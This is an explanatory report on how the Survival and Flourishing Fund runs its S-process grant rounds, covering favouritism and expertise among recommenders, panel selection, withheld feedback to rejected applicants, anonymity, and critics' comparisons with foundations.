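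A higher ranking from an acquaintance could still reflect better information, so SFF would also have to look at results. If acquaintances know more, their ratings should predict success more accurately. If they are favouring friends, projects that only just won funding through a personal connection should do worse than those that only just won it without one. SFF would need to compare these borderline projects as well as the averages, because a few outstanding organisations could raise the familiar group's average even if weaker ones benefited from favouritism.

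Measuring the results would be the difficult part, because a policy institute may have one important success in ten years and SFF generally doesn't track what grantees do.

### Evidence from medical research grants

Researchers have been able to run similar tests on medical research grants because scientists leave a record of publications and citations. Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, studied 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1995. The council at first refused to release the reviewers' scores, so Wennerås and Wold obtained them through the courts.

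Each applicant went to one of 11 committees, where five reviewers gave scores from 0 to 4 for scientific competence, relevance and methods. Wennerås and Wold then used regression to compare the competence scores of applicants with similar publication records, allowing for sex, nationality, education, field, university, committee and other differences.

Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher than similar applicants without one. An applicant without a tie would have needed 67 more "impact points" to make up the difference. This measure adds up the citation rates of the journals in which a person has published, and the average applicant had 40 points. The estimate of 67 was imprecise, with a range of 29 to 105, partly because only about one applicant in eight had a tie.

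The council didn't let reviewers score applicants they had ties to, so the extra points came from the other reviewers. Wennerås and Wold concluded that excluding the tied reviewer was not enough to prevent favouritism. At SFF, the other recommenders could likewise favour an applicant after a colleague's recusal.

The tied applicants had also published more, on average, so they deserved part of their higher scores. The 0.22 points were in addition to that part. But journal prestige is a crude measure of a scientist, and the other reviewers may have known about strengths it missed.

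A later replication with new applications to the council adjusted for differences between committees and between fields. Women now scored about 10% higher than comparable men, the opposite of what Wennerås and Wold had found. But applicants of either sex with a tie to a reviewer still received a bonus of around 15%. This bonus persisted even though the effect of sex had reversed, so the original finding about ties is less likely to have been a fluke of one year.

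Neither Swedish result shows whether the ties led the council to choose worse research. The economist Danielle Li studied this question using almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), an early draft of the research, counts a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. This measures how close their research subjects are, and the two might never have met.

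Related applicants may simply be better scientists, so Li needed a fair comparison. NIH committees have both temporary members and permanent ones, who serve four-year terms and have more influence. Li compared applicants who were reviewed at the same meeting and had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but who differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent.

Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1% in relative terms, so a 20% chance would become about 20.6%. The effect was equivalent to improving the application's quality by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

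Li measured the quality of applications by counting citations to papers that applicants published on the proposed topic soon after the review. This worked for rejected applications too, because NIH applicants often submit nearly finished research. The link between committees' scores and later results was over 50% stronger for applicants who worked in the same area as a permanent member. Reviewers were biased towards work in their own area, but they were also better at judging its quality.

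Li estimated that treating these applicants as unrelated would have lowered the quality of NIH-funded research by 2% to 3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding closely linked reviewers at about 3%. The published version of Li's paper, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concludes only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias.

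Familiarity with a subject can make reviewers harsher. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers who were intellectually closer to an applicant gave harsher evaluations. A specialist can find faults that others miss, so an SFF recommender who knows the research but not the researchers may be the strictest judge on the panel.

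### When one enthusiast is enough

These results support the view that acquaintance brings both bias and information, but the sizes of the effects don't apply to SFF. An NIH committee averages its members' votes, so if one of 30 members raises a score by a full point out of friendship, the average moves by about 0.03. At SFF, one favourable opinion can decide whether a project gets any money.

Knowing one recommender helps an applicant less when more recommenders read the application closely. Suppose each careful reader has a 10% chance of becoming enthusiastic about a project, or 30% if they know the applicant. With three careful readers, an unknown applicant has a 27% chance of finding at least one enthusiast. If one of the three knows the applicant, the chance rises to 43%. With twelve careful readers, knowing one of them raises the chance only from 72% to 78%.

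These percentages are invented, but in 2026 applicants could expect only about three full evaluations per application. Recommenders also choose many of the applications they investigate, so they are more likely to carefully read an application from someone they know.

In Li's model of grant review, an impartial reviewer recommends a project if its expected value is above U, the value of the best alternative use of the money. A reviewer who would personally enjoy seeing the project funded adds a private benefit, B, and so recommends it whenever its expected value is above U − B. If U is 6 and B is 1, the biased reviewer will support a project worth 5.5.

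In the model, a committee makes the decision after receiving an expert's recommendation. It follows a slightly biased expert because the expert's information is useful, but ignores one whose bias is too large. SFF has no committee that must approve each recommender's choices. Tallinn can give a biased recommender a smaller budget, but that also reduces the money for the recommender's better choices. He can also adjust an individual grant if he notices the bias.

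SFF's arrangement also helps outsiders, because one curious recommender can fund them even if the other eleven prefer familiar applicants. An outsider's chances therefore depend heavily on how varied the panel is and how much time its members have.

The advantages of insiders may also discourage outsiders from applying, which no study of applications can detect. Li warned in an interview with the American Economic Association that a "clubby" field could put off students from minorities or rural institutions before they entered it. Good researchers might likewise not apply to SFF if they assume it funds only its own circle.

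### How SFF chooses recommenders

According to Mowshowitz, in 2021 Tallinn listed people he thought would be good recommenders, with some input from other funders, and asked if they would serve. He then chose the panel using several rules of thumb and some randomness. He wanted a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning members.

Recommenders are chosen partly at random and the membership changes, so the advantage doesn't always go to the same applicants. An applicant who knows two recommenders this year may know none next year. But the random draw is limited to people on a list, and Tallinn was most likely to list people he or his advisers had heard of.

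Choosing recommenders for variety had limited effects that year. Mowshowitz found that only one of the other five recommenders shared many of his doubts about effective altruism. The two of them changed some decisions, but he felt they mostly failed to get their main points across.

SFF has since tried to find recommenders outside its circle. Before the 2026 rounds, it publicly asked for suggestions of recommenders and of networks where it might find them. It listed the expertise it wanted, including brain-computer interfaces, AI for animals, free speech, monopolies in AI and the interests of the global majority. However, it posted the request on LessWrong, whose readers include many people already in SFF's circle. Readers tend to name people they know, so suggestions of networks could help SFF reach more people outside its circle than suggestions of individuals.

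### New tracks and new circles

The Freedom and Fairness Tracks brought in recommenders with different priorities. The recommenders who agreed to be named in 2024 included the blogger Scott Alexander and Benjamin Todd, who co-founded an effective altruist careers charity, on the Main Track, and the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman on the Fairness Track. SFF published how much each track recommended for each grantee, so readers can check whether the new panels funded different organisations.

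| Track in 2024 | Total recommended | To grantees with nothing from the Main Track | To grantees with no Speculation Grant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Freedom | $3.29 million | $1.82 million (55%) | $0 |
| Fairness | $2.26 million | $2.10 million (93%) | $1.87 million (83%) |

The Fairness Track's grantees included research groups at Brown University, the University of Rhode Island and the University of California, Berkeley, none of which received anything from the Main Track. This comparison slightly exaggerates how much the panels disagreed, because the software takes account of what an applicant has already received. A Main Track recommender who liked a project might give it nothing if the Fairness Track had already met its needs.

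The last column shows that only nine of the 80 projects had no Speculation Grant, and eight of those nine received money from the Fairness Track. The usual filter would have excluded projects without a Speculation Grant, so a recommender or SFF's staff must have let them into the round by another route. The Fairness panel thought they were worth a total of $1.87 million.

This could mean the panel found good projects that SFF's usual network had overlooked. It could also mean the three Fairness recommenders brought in organisations from their own networks, since SFF allows recommenders to invite applicants. In that case, the track gave a new set of insiders the advantage the old set already had. SFF's list doesn't show who invited whom, or how well the recommenders knew these groups.

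Having several circles is still better for applicants than having one, because an organisation that nobody on the Main Track knows may be familiar to someone on another panel. It hardly helps organisations that nobody on any panel knows.

The Synthetic Mean Recommender also helped a few projects without a champion in 2024. It was the only source of money for three of them, History Lab, Pour Demain and The Future Society, which received a total of $194,000. An applicant can therefore get some money if many recommenders rate it fairly well, but the amounts have been small.

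The panels' influence also depends on Tallinn. The Fairness Track directed 12% of the money in 2024 but 5% in 2025, when the Freedom Track directed 41%. In 2024 the Freedom Track's choices had been much closer to the Main Track's. The change gave less weight to the Fairness panel, which had the most unusual grantees, though Tallinn may have had good reasons for preferring the Freedom panel's judgement.

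For its 2026 theme rounds, SFF said it would select recommenders with expertise in each theme, so a climate researcher doesn't have to compete for the attention of a panel that mostly knows people in AI safety.

However, the same Speculators screen applications for every round, so an animal charity may have excellent contacts among the theme round's recommenders and still fail to interest a Speculator. SFF has asked Speculators to bear in mind that the new rounds may support projects it wouldn't have funded before. Recommenders can also let in projects that Speculators passed over, and the Fairness Track's results suggest that this can matter a great deal if recommenders have time to do it.

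Specialists also have their own circles, which may be tighter in a small field than in AI safety. Li's findings suggest that specialists will favour work like their own but also judge it better. When SFF's usual recommenders know little about a subject, the specialists' added knowledge is probably worth some added bias.

### Experience and independence

Stein-Perlman raised the opposite concern, writing that many recommenders in the 2026 round lacked experience or information about grantmaking and that several were "predictably bad choices". He didn't name them or explain why they were predictably bad. Ethan's reply on behalf of SFC didn't address this criticism.

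His complaint is hard to reconcile with the demand for outsiders. The people with the most experience of AI safety grants have usually spent years in the field and know many of the applicants. An outsider has fewer friends among the applicants, but also can't tell as easily whether a research plan is original or whether an organisation has kept its promises. Stein-Perlman accepts that funders can in theory ignore weak recommenders, but he thinks the choice of recommenders matters in practice at SFF.

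Giving recommenders better resources, as Stein-Perlman suggested, would ease this conflict. A new recommender with a good file of facts about an applicant would depend less on a colleague who knows the applicant. But if the file consists mainly of other funders' opinions, the new recommender will absorb the existing circle's views of applicants.

SFF could also ensure that unfamiliar applicants get a proper reading. Suppose that 60 of 200 applications come from organisations where no recommender knows anyone. If each of the twelve recommenders used ten of their 50 required evaluations on these, each application would get two careful readings. That would take each recommender around three and a half to four hours, within the time they already spend on evaluations. Familiar applicants would get a little less attention, but this would harm them less than it would harm unfamiliar ones.

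## What rejected applicants and the public are told

SFF tells rejected applicants the outcome but not the reason. In its general FAQ, last updated in March 2026, SFF offers feedback only to applicants it has recommended for funding and tells the others to expect none "of any kind", without explaining the policy. Donors and the public learn who received money and how much, but rarely why, and many of the people who made the decisions are anonymous.

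### Who gets feedback

Most applicants who reach the recommenders now receive some money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) listed 88 recommendations from about 120 proposals in 2025. In November 2026, its website listed 115 from about 200 for that year's main round. That leaves roughly 30 evaluated applicants with nothing in 2025 and 85 in 2026. The 2026 main round totaled $63.64 million, more than twice the top of SFF's estimate, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had joined Tallinn as a funder.

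SFF also rejects applicants whom no Speculator has approved. They may be the larger group, but SFF doesn't announce how many there are. They are the hardest to give feedback to, because the Speculators who passed over an application may have written nothing about it.

SFF doesn't describe in its FAQ what feedback successful applicants receive. A commenter on *Lightcone Commons* who works on SFF's process wrote that SFF asks recommenders to give the organisations they evaluate "some amount of positive or negative feedback". Recommenders finish their evaluations before anyone knows who will be funded, because the funders settle the budgets at the end. So if recommenders provide this feedback, SFF holds comments meant for applicants it later rejects, but its policy prevents it from passing them on.

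### What a rejection leaves open

A rejected group can't tell why it was rejected. Every recommender may have skimmed its application in 18 seconds. Two recommenders may have studied it and liked it, but the money may have run out before the group could be funded. Or someone on the panel may have thought the project would do harm and persuaded the others.

A rejected group's next step should depend on why it was rejected. If nobody read its application closely, it should rewrite the opening. If it narrowly missed funding, it should look for another donor and apply again with much the same plan. If it worried the panel, it should first find out what the danger is.

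SFF's standard advice is to reapply, because new recommenders will probably see the application. This suits the first two groups but is poor advice for the third, which could reapply every year without learning why nobody funds it.

Rejected applicants also can't assume that their work was weak. Mowshowitz wrote in July 2026, before the total was known, that he would have been happy for his choices to get vastly more money than the round was going to have. The round turned out much larger than SFF had planned, but some of the 85 may still have been good projects that just missed the funding cutoff.

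### Near misses that SFF has published

A few applicants could work out that they had come close. For its 2025 list of further funding opportunities, SFF reran the allocation as if the funder had another $5 million, and again with another $15 million. It published the extra amount each organisation would have received if that amount was at least $100,000 or at least 10% of the organisation's base request. SFF had published a similar list for 2024.

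Most of the organisations on the 2025 list had already been recommended some money, but a few don't appear among that year's recipients.

| Organisation with no listed grant in 2025 | With $5 million more | With $15 million more |
|---|---:|---:|
| Manifold for Charity, which runs Manifund | $580,000 | $780,000 |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence | $360,000 | $510,000 |
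| Non-Trivial Ventures | $20,000 | $90,000 |

This was valuable news for Manifund. It had the second-largest share of the extra $5 million, so at least one recommender with influence over that money must have thought well of it. Without the list, Manifund would have looked the same as an applicant that everybody had dismissed. Non-Trivial Ventures appears in SFF's 2026 results with $315,000, including a matching pledge of $40,000. This fits SFF's advice to try again, though a single case can't show that near misses usually succeed later.

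SFF made the list to help other donors, and it leaves out applicants below the threshold. But the same simulation produces a figure for every applicant in the round. SFF could privately send each rejected group its own figure and the number of recommenders who evaluated it in full, without anyone having to write feedback. For example, a group might learn that three recommenders had evaluated it in full and that it would have received nothing even if the round had distributed another $15 million.

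These figures would be least reliable for applicants far from the funding cutoff. Recommenders stop adjusting curves that are unlikely to affect a grant, so an applicant's simulated amount may reflect only a first impression. SFF could deal with this by sending broad categories instead of dollar amounts.

### Arguments for saying nothing

The obvious reason to withhold written feedback is that writing it takes time. Recommenders already work well beyond their 30 hours, and a comment that could reach an applicant takes more care than a note to colleagues. It has to be accurate, can't repeat what a reference said in confidence, and shouldn't identify an anonymous colleague.

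Feedback can also lead to arguments. If SFF tells a group that recommenders doubted it could hire two engineers by June, the group may reply with the engineers' names. By then the round is over and nobody can reopen the decision, so the exchange takes up both sides' time and may leave the applicant angrier than if SFF had given no feedback.

Some feedback teaches applicants to write better applications without improving their work. For example, a group told "Your impact was unclear" can fix that with a more confident paragraph. Mowshowitz's public advice had a similar effect. This objection is weaker against comments about the project itself, since a group told that another laboratory has already done its experiment can't solve the problem by rewriting the application.

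Explaining a rejection is also harder for SFF than for a funder with a single decision-maker. SFF's recommenders don't vote to reject anyone, and each may have a different reason for not funding an applicant. One may doubt the theory, another may dislike the budget, and many others may not have read past the first page. A single official explanation would therefore be partly invented. SFF could instead pass on one recommender's opinion and label it as such. That would be honest, but it might lead the applicant to change something that the next panel would have liked.

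Recommenders may write less frankly if they know that applicants will read their notes. That is a good reason not to forward the notes, but recommenders can still write separate comments for applicants, which SFF apparently already requests.

### What two sentences would take

The main round of 2026 had about 85 rejections after evaluation. The three theme rounds will add some, so 150 is a reasonable planning figure. At ten minutes per application, a staff member would need 25 hours to read the notes and write each applicant two sentences. Having a recommender check each message for five minutes would add 12.5 hours, or about an hour each for a panel of twelve.

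If a third of the applicants replied and each answer took 20 minutes, staff would need another 17 hours, though SFF could avoid most of that by stating in advance that it won't discuss decisions. Even if the notes were so poor that staff had to spend half an hour on each application, the messages would take 75 hours. At $75 an hour, that would cost about $5,600, less than 0.01 per cent of what the main round distributed.

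The time needed to write feedback is therefore a weak justification on its own for the present policy, at least for applicants who reached the recommenders. If reapplying takes a group ten hours, feedback that took about 38 hours to write would save more time than it took once it had spared four groups a hopeless second attempt. Feedback might also improve projects, although it's hard to say how often two sentences would do so.

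The fairness argument seems stronger to outsiders than to people with friends on the panel. SFF lets recommenders share their own inputs privately or publicly, and that rule doesn't forbid them from telling a rejected applicant what they thought of the application. An applicant who knows a recommender can therefore ask informally, while one who knows nobody has only the FAQ. Because SFF gives no official feedback, informal feedback is all that applicants can get, and most of it goes to people who already had an advantage.

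Confidentiality doesn't explain the policy. In its announcement for 2026, SFF promises not to share an applicant's materials or evaluations beyond its advisers, affiliates, evaluators and other potential funders without the applicant's permission. The promise protects applicants from disclosure to outsiders, so SFF could tell an applicant about its own evaluation without breaking it.

Funders with far more rejections than SFF have found less laborious ways to explain their decisions. ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, received 654 applications and funded 42. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he apologised to the other 612 applicants collectively and listed the main reasons for rejection: too little time to evaluate an idea thoroughly, complicated conflicts of interest, too little money, or a poor match with the programme's approach. Applicants couldn't tell which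 reason applied to them, but they learned that a rejection didn't necessarily mean their idea was bad.

In the forum discussion *how to properly reject ai safety fellowship applicants*, a contributor describes a more useful form of feedback. Some organisations that receive many applications send everyone the same account of what strong candidates did and where weaker ones fell short, and candidates compare their own applications with it. Fellowship applicants often answer the same test question, so they are easier to compare than a biosecurity laboratory and a policy institute, but SFF could still write one page for each broad type of project. This would carry some risk of coaching applicants, though they would all get the same advice.

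### What SFF publishes about its grants

SFF tells the public more about successful applicants than many private donors would. Its results list the recipient, the amount, the charity that receives the money and a short statement of purpose. In 2024 and 2025 they also showed how much came from each track and how much the applicant had already received as a Speculation Grant. For matching pledges, SFF also published the rate and deadline. In 2026 it listed Tallinn's and Moskovitz's contributions separately.

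Anyone can use a spreadsheet to find out which causes a track favoured or how much a group depends on Tallinn's funding. SFF explains the algorithm in enough detail for a reader to work through small examples by hand.

The stated purposes are much less informative. All 115 entries for 2026 begin with "General support". A few continue with a description, such as AuthorBot's project to depict well-behaved AI in books, but most add only the project's name or nothing. General support is a sensible way to fund a charity because the charity can change its plans without asking permission, but readers of the list can't tell what persuaded the recommenders. The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, has published explanations for many of its grants.

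SFF doesn't publish the names of rejected applicants, except for the near misses on its lists of further funding opportunities. It also doesn't publish the reasons for its decisions or individual recommenders' curves and notes. Keeping most rejections private is easy to defend, because a public rejection could hurt a small charity's reputation with other donors, who might not realise that nobody had read its application. SFF could publish totals without this risk, such as the number of applicants that received no full evaluation.

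Individual recommenders fill some of the gap. After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz published his views on a number of applicants. In 2024 he announced a separate, extensive list of charities he thought donors should consider, and he has since published a second edition and planned a third. These guides give donors some of the reasoning that SFF's tables lack, but they reflect one person's judgement and focus on groups he recommends, so they offer no feedback to rejected groups he left out.

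### Named and anonymous evaluators

Recommenders decide for themselves whether SFF may publish their names. The share who agreed rose between 2021 and 2025.

| Round | Recommenders | Publicly named |
|---|---:|---|
| Second half of 2021 | 6 | 3: Mowshowitz, Habryka and the AI researcher Beth Barnes |
| 2024 | 12 | 6: three from the Main Track, two from Freedom, one from Fairness |
| 2025 | 12 | 9: four from the Main Track, two from Freedom, three from Fairness |
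| 2026 main round | 12 | At least 2: Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz, who named themselves |

The 2026 figure is a minimum because it counts only people who wrote about the round under their own names while it was in progress. Another recommender commented on Stein-Perlman's post.

The Freedom Track directed $13.99 million in 2025, and one of its three recommenders was anonymous. If the three had equal budgets, the anonymous one directed about $4.7 million.

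Speculators are less visible. SFF's February 2025 list names 18 of about 40 and gives email addresses for six. Outsiders can't check the unnamed ones for conflicts of interest.

There are good reasons to let evaluators stay anonymous. An evaluator who rejects an organisation this year may apply for a job there next year. An anonymous recommender can call a famous group's work useless without losing friends. Anonymity also protects evaluators from lobbying. Mowshowitz fears that rich new donors will be unable to have normal friendships and conversations once people know they are giving money away, and he has had the same worry about evaluators.

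He says it hasn't happened to him at SFF so far, although he has served four times under his own name. This is some evidence that the danger is manageable, but he is an established writer with his own audience, and a junior researcher whose next employer is among the applicants has more to fear.

Publishing recommenders' names also lets outsiders check the results for conflicts of interest. SFF named Nate Soares as a Main Track recommender in 2025. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received recommendations totaling $1,607,000 in that round. Because SFF published both his name and the amounts by track, readers can see that all but $46,000 came from the Freedom Track, on which he didn't serve.

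SFF can prevent much of the lobbying without keeping recommenders' names secret permanently, because it announces them only with the results, when applicants can no longer influence the decisions. This works less well for recommenders who serve again the next year, and hardly at all for Speculators, who consider requests all year.

SFF could give each speculator a permanent number. If it listed a Speculation Grant under, say, Speculator 14, readers could see whether the same person kept funding the same group and whether later panels agreed, without learning who the person was. Numbers would be riskier for recommenders because the tracks are small. If two of the three Freedom Track recommenders published their own allocations, anyone could subtract them from the track's total to find the third's. SFF accepts this possibility in its rules on sharing and asks only that people not unmask colleagues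 on purpose.

Lightcone Commons, by contrast, lets every funder and evaluator on the platform see who the evaluators are by default. It allows pseudonyms, but Habryka warns that people who hide their identity are less likely to be invited or to attract money from new funders. This arrangement informs donors, but applicants benefit only if the names also become public, as several did when the platform launched.

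### The Initiative Committee

SFF also helps Tallinn give money away through its Initiative Committee, which looks for recipients itself and doesn't take proposals. According to SFF's *Initiative Committee* page, the committee hosts discussions between Tallinn, the SFF advisers Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters, who approve or disapprove each grant. People can leave messages at an email address that SFF describes as "by-default unresponsive".

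SFF's list for 2024 has 28 entries totaling about $16.6 million, although one of two identical $100,000 entries could be a duplicate. The main round distributed $19.86 million that year. The committee's largest grant was $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The committee also gave Lightcone Infrastructure $1.72 million for general support, more than three times the amount recommended for it in the main round.

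Someone who followed only the main round would have missed nearly half the money distributed through these two routes, and might have misjudged which organisations Tallinn valued most.

SFF publishes a list of the committee's grants, which includes a $200,000 "unconditional gift" in 2024 to Mowshowitz, one of the main first-hand sources on how SFF works. He had published his longest criticism of the process three years earlier, and nothing suggests that the money changed his views, but readers of his later, mostly favourable remarks should know about it.

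The case for secrecy is different for the committee, which doesn't ask anyone to spend days on a form and so owes nobody feedback. Tallinn also takes part in its discussions about his own money. But unlike the tracks, the voters don't compete with other evaluators in public results, and SFF gives neither their names nor their reasons. If a voter had a tie to a recipient, the public would have no way to find out. SFF could keep the voters anonymous and still state, next to each grant, whether any of them had declared a tie.

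### Room for disagreement and criticism

SFF has sometimes chosen to show disagreement it could have hidden. For example, the second 2021 panel unanimously decided to give up its veto over which grants the round endorsed, so that nobody would mistake a recommender's silence for approval.

That decision was also good for the public, because the asterisk system keeps the most disputed grants on the list, whereas a veto would have removed them. Those are the grants a reader would most want to know about.

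Recommenders seldom use the asterisk. SFF reported none for the second half of 2023. In 2024 one grant had them, $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute. In 2025 two grants did, $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology and $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, which at least two recommenders disowned. SFF doesn't publish who objected or why, so a donor thinking of supporting Ovelle Bio has to guess what the concern is. The lack of an asterisk doesn't mean that everyone approved, either, since a recommender may dislike a grant without wanting to denounce it.

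Recommenders are also free to criticise SFF and to publish both the first and final versions of their inputs. Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz criticised the 2026 round before the funders made their decisions.

In one case, however, the recommender who endorsed Stein-Perlman's post agreed to SFF's suggestion not to write about their main concern until there was a final policy in September.

SFF may have had a fair reason for suggesting the delay. Criticism of a draft can be out of date within weeks, and it could have alarmed applicants about a rule that SFF never adopted. But SFF expected to announce the main round's results in September too, so the delay meant that applicants wouldn't hear about the problem while the decisions were still open. The recommender could have declined the suggestion, but an evaluator who hopes for another invitation may find that hard.

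The recommender may never publish the criticism. They later commented that, now that Lightcone Commons existed, attacking SFF would feel like hitting it when it was down. The recommender never said what the criticism was about, so outsiders can't match it to anything SFF has done since. By November, Ethan, the head of SFC, had published an update on its operations. SFF says the update covers, among other things, how the company relates to risk and autonomy.

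### The limits on advocacy

Neither Stein-Perlman nor the other recommender linked the unnamed concern to advocacy. Stein-Perlman did complain about new eligibility rules in the same post, but SFF could have been writing a policy about many other things.

Stein-Perlman described the rules as confusing. Some of them were meant to keep SFF from funding a large fraction of projects that it counted as advocacy. He said the rules had wasted evaluators' time, caused uncertainty and even chaos for various groups, and might lead SFF to miss good grants. For example, a recommender could spend an hour on a campaign group before discovering that it is, or might be, ineligible.

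SFF's 2026 announcement gave applicants little warning of this. Its answers about eligibility cover legal status, countries, deadlines and Speculation Grants. It even invited work on "policy advocacy" in the climate round and "legislative advocacy" in the animal welfare round. SFF may have wanted different limits for different causes, but applicants to the main round would have had to guess that.

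The results show that the limits weren't a ban. SFF recommended about $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Of that, $1,017,000 came from Tallinn. SFF also recommended $38,000 for the group's German counterpart.

However, several groups that lobby or campaign on AI policy received substantial recommendations in 2025 but are missing from the 2026 list. They include the AI Policy Institute ($1,635,000), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund ($772,000) and Encode ($516,000). The new rules may have excluded these groups, but the groups may equally have failed to impress the recommenders, found money elsewhere or not applied. SFF also sometimes adds grants to its lists later. Since SFF publishes neither a full list of rejections nor the reasons for them, readers can't tell from its results which explanation is right.

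A campaign group thinking of applying in 2027 would need to know what counts as advocacy, and whether SFF judges each project separately or limits advocacy's share of the round. If SFF limits the share, an eligible group could be rejected because other campaigners had applied, and under the current feedback policy SFF wouldn't tell it that this was the reason.

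## Whether the faults lie in the S-process or in how SFF runs it

Stein-Perlman finds the basic idea of the S-process attractive and attributes most of SFF's problems to bad execution. If he is right, SFF could rewrite its form, repair its software and keep everything else. But if the S-process itself is at fault, donors who moved to another platform that uses it would face the same problems.

The S-process consists only of the evaluators' curves, the algorithm that combines them and the funder's final decision on whom to trust. SFF chose the other features of its grant rounds, including the long form, the annual deadline, the changing panels and the rule that every recommender must skim the whole pool.

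### A foundation or a competing panel

In *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, Stein-Perlman compared the S-process with a foundation. With a foundation, a donor gives money and broad instructions, leaves the details to the staff and steps in only when convinced they are making a mistake. With an S-process, the donor asks several recommenders what each would do with every possible budget, then funds the most convincing. Stein-Perlman didn't know which was better. He mostly listed advantages of foundations, as goals for a good S-process, and included some of Habryka's replies to a draft.

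Several of these advantages come from having permanent staff. A foundation can act quickly, keep a sensitive grant private or make an unusual pledge. It can also steer the organisations it funds, for instance by offering a charity $500,000 on condition that it hires a finance director. An SFF recommender can only tell the charity what they would like to see. The charity has little reason to comply, because it doesn't know how much money the recommender will control or whether they will serve again.

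Permanent staff also build up knowledge of the field. Stein-Perlman thought an S-process might do slightly better than SFF on this, but not as well as Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Habryka replied that an S-process could do much better than Coefficient Giving, but called this "pretty unproven".

A commenter added that foundations can decide a project should exist and then look for people to do it. Someone who serves as a recommender for three months and then returns to another job can't make that commitment. Another commenter, who had been trying to start projects in reproductive genetics, said that each such grant took at least days of work, and more often weeks or months. That work is easily wasted if no funder has set aside a budget for the subject. Speculators can do some of this work, but the commenter thought their budgets were too small for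 biology, where a grant may need to be several hundred thousand dollars.

Stein-Perlman also thought that foundation staff could concentrate on finding good grants, while recommenders spend effort competing with one another and making their choices look good to the funder. Habryka replied that bureaucratic institutions also demand a lot of pointless work for each grant. Neither gave figures, so it's unclear which arrangement wastes more time.

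Habryka and Stein-Perlman disagreed most sharply over whether an S-process protects donors from being misled. Habryka believed it did, but Stein-Perlman couldn't see why, arguing that recommenders have a strong incentive to tell the funder what it wants to hear and that competition adds to it. Habryka replied that in an S-process, evaluators with different worldviews examine one another's work, so the funder hears criticism. He argued that a foundation's staff, by contrast, share a reputation, so they form a "mutual reputation protection alliance" and present a united front to the donor.

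As Habryka argues, a foundation officer who tells the donor that a colleague's grants are poor damages the institution that employs them both, whereas a recommender who criticises another may gain budget. But recommenders also work in the same small field, and some will want jobs, grants or future invitations that their colleagues can influence. SFF's panels publicly disowned only two grants in 2025, though they may have been much franker in their private notes, which the funder reads.

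Competing evaluators also create a risk that a single decision-maker would not. When any one of several people can approve a project, the most optimistic person decides, even if wrong. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of twelve recommenders has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one, there is a 46% chance that at least one of them will. Stein-Perlman gave this objection only partial weight because he liked the idea of funding the best projects according to several different views, and he accepted that bureaucracies tend to settle on one cautious view.

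### Which faults come with the design

The S-process makes grant sizes hard to predict because the funder decides how much to give after seeing the recommenders' evaluations. In his conversation with Chen, Habryka defended this order because it lets a funder who expected to give $2 million look at the recommenders' reasoning, check whether anyone is gaming the system, and decide to give $200,000 or nothing. A funder could reduce the uncertainty for applicants by guaranteeing a minimum budget in advance, but the division among recommenders would still be undecided. Stein-Perlman considers some of this inevitable in a system that avoids handing power to the evaluators, and he counts avoiding that as one of SFF's successes.

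Poor steering has the same cause, because a recommender can't promise money that the funder has yet to assign. Mowshowitz describes another difficulty that seems built into the S-process. Each curve has to reduce many conflicting considerations to a single value for the next dollar, and he doesn't know how to avoid this without making the process even more complex.

Lack of continuity has more to do with SFF's choices. The algorithm works equally well if the same evaluators serve for ten years, and Habryka told Chen that a recommender could be a team instead of a person. An S-process doesn't have to rely on newcomers either, and Stein-Perlman would include professional grantmakers on the panel. Habryka is more sceptical of them, because he thinks people who only make grants lose touch with the work they judge.

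Coordination with other funders is weak partly because some of them don't take part in the S-process. Stein-Perlman complains that recommenders pay too little attention to what Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Coefficient Giving's money, will do. Good Ventures fully funds some organisations and is often happy for more flexible donors to support projects it won't fund. If a recommender gives $300,000 to an organisation that Good Ventures would have funded anyway, the organisation may end up with no more money. The S-process algorithm coordinates participating donors well because it counts what each has already given, but it can't solve this problem for donors outside the process.

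The yearly calendar is harder to classify, but it appears to be SFF's choice. An S-process needs rounds of some kind because it compares applicants with one another, yet those rounds don't have to be annual. SFF ran two a year until 2023, and the second round that year even served two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). A funder's limited time may be a good reason for the annual deadline, since each round takes a fixed amount of work. Someone has to recruit the panel, the evaluators have to learn about the applicants, and the funder has to decide whom to trust.

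The application form, the software faults and the refusal to give feedback don't follow from the S-process. Habryka told Chen that he had tried for years to get the form changed and failed. Chen, who had applied to SFF for Manifund, called the form the most complicated application he had ever seen, but he praised SFF's unrestricted grants and the speed of its Speculation Grants.

Lightspeed Grants is the best available comparison because it shared SFF's main funder and much of its method but was run by a different organisation, Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure. It had about five evaluators. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, it arranged a charitable sponsor for successful applicants who needed one. Its application form took one to two hours, and it aimed to decide within 60 days. This shows that an S-process doesn't require SFF's paperwork or timetable. Lightspeed is weaker evidence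 about continuity, since a single round can't show whether evaluators would keep track of grantees from year to year.

### Why Habryka built another platform

Habryka mainly criticized SFF's administrators. He told Chen that SFF's board, made up of Andrew Critch, Eric Rogstad and Ethan, had become risk-averse and had too many opinions about which grants to allow. He objected to a rule that, as he described it, permanently barred applicants from SFF money for anything resembling advocacy of violence, even a joke by a fictional character.

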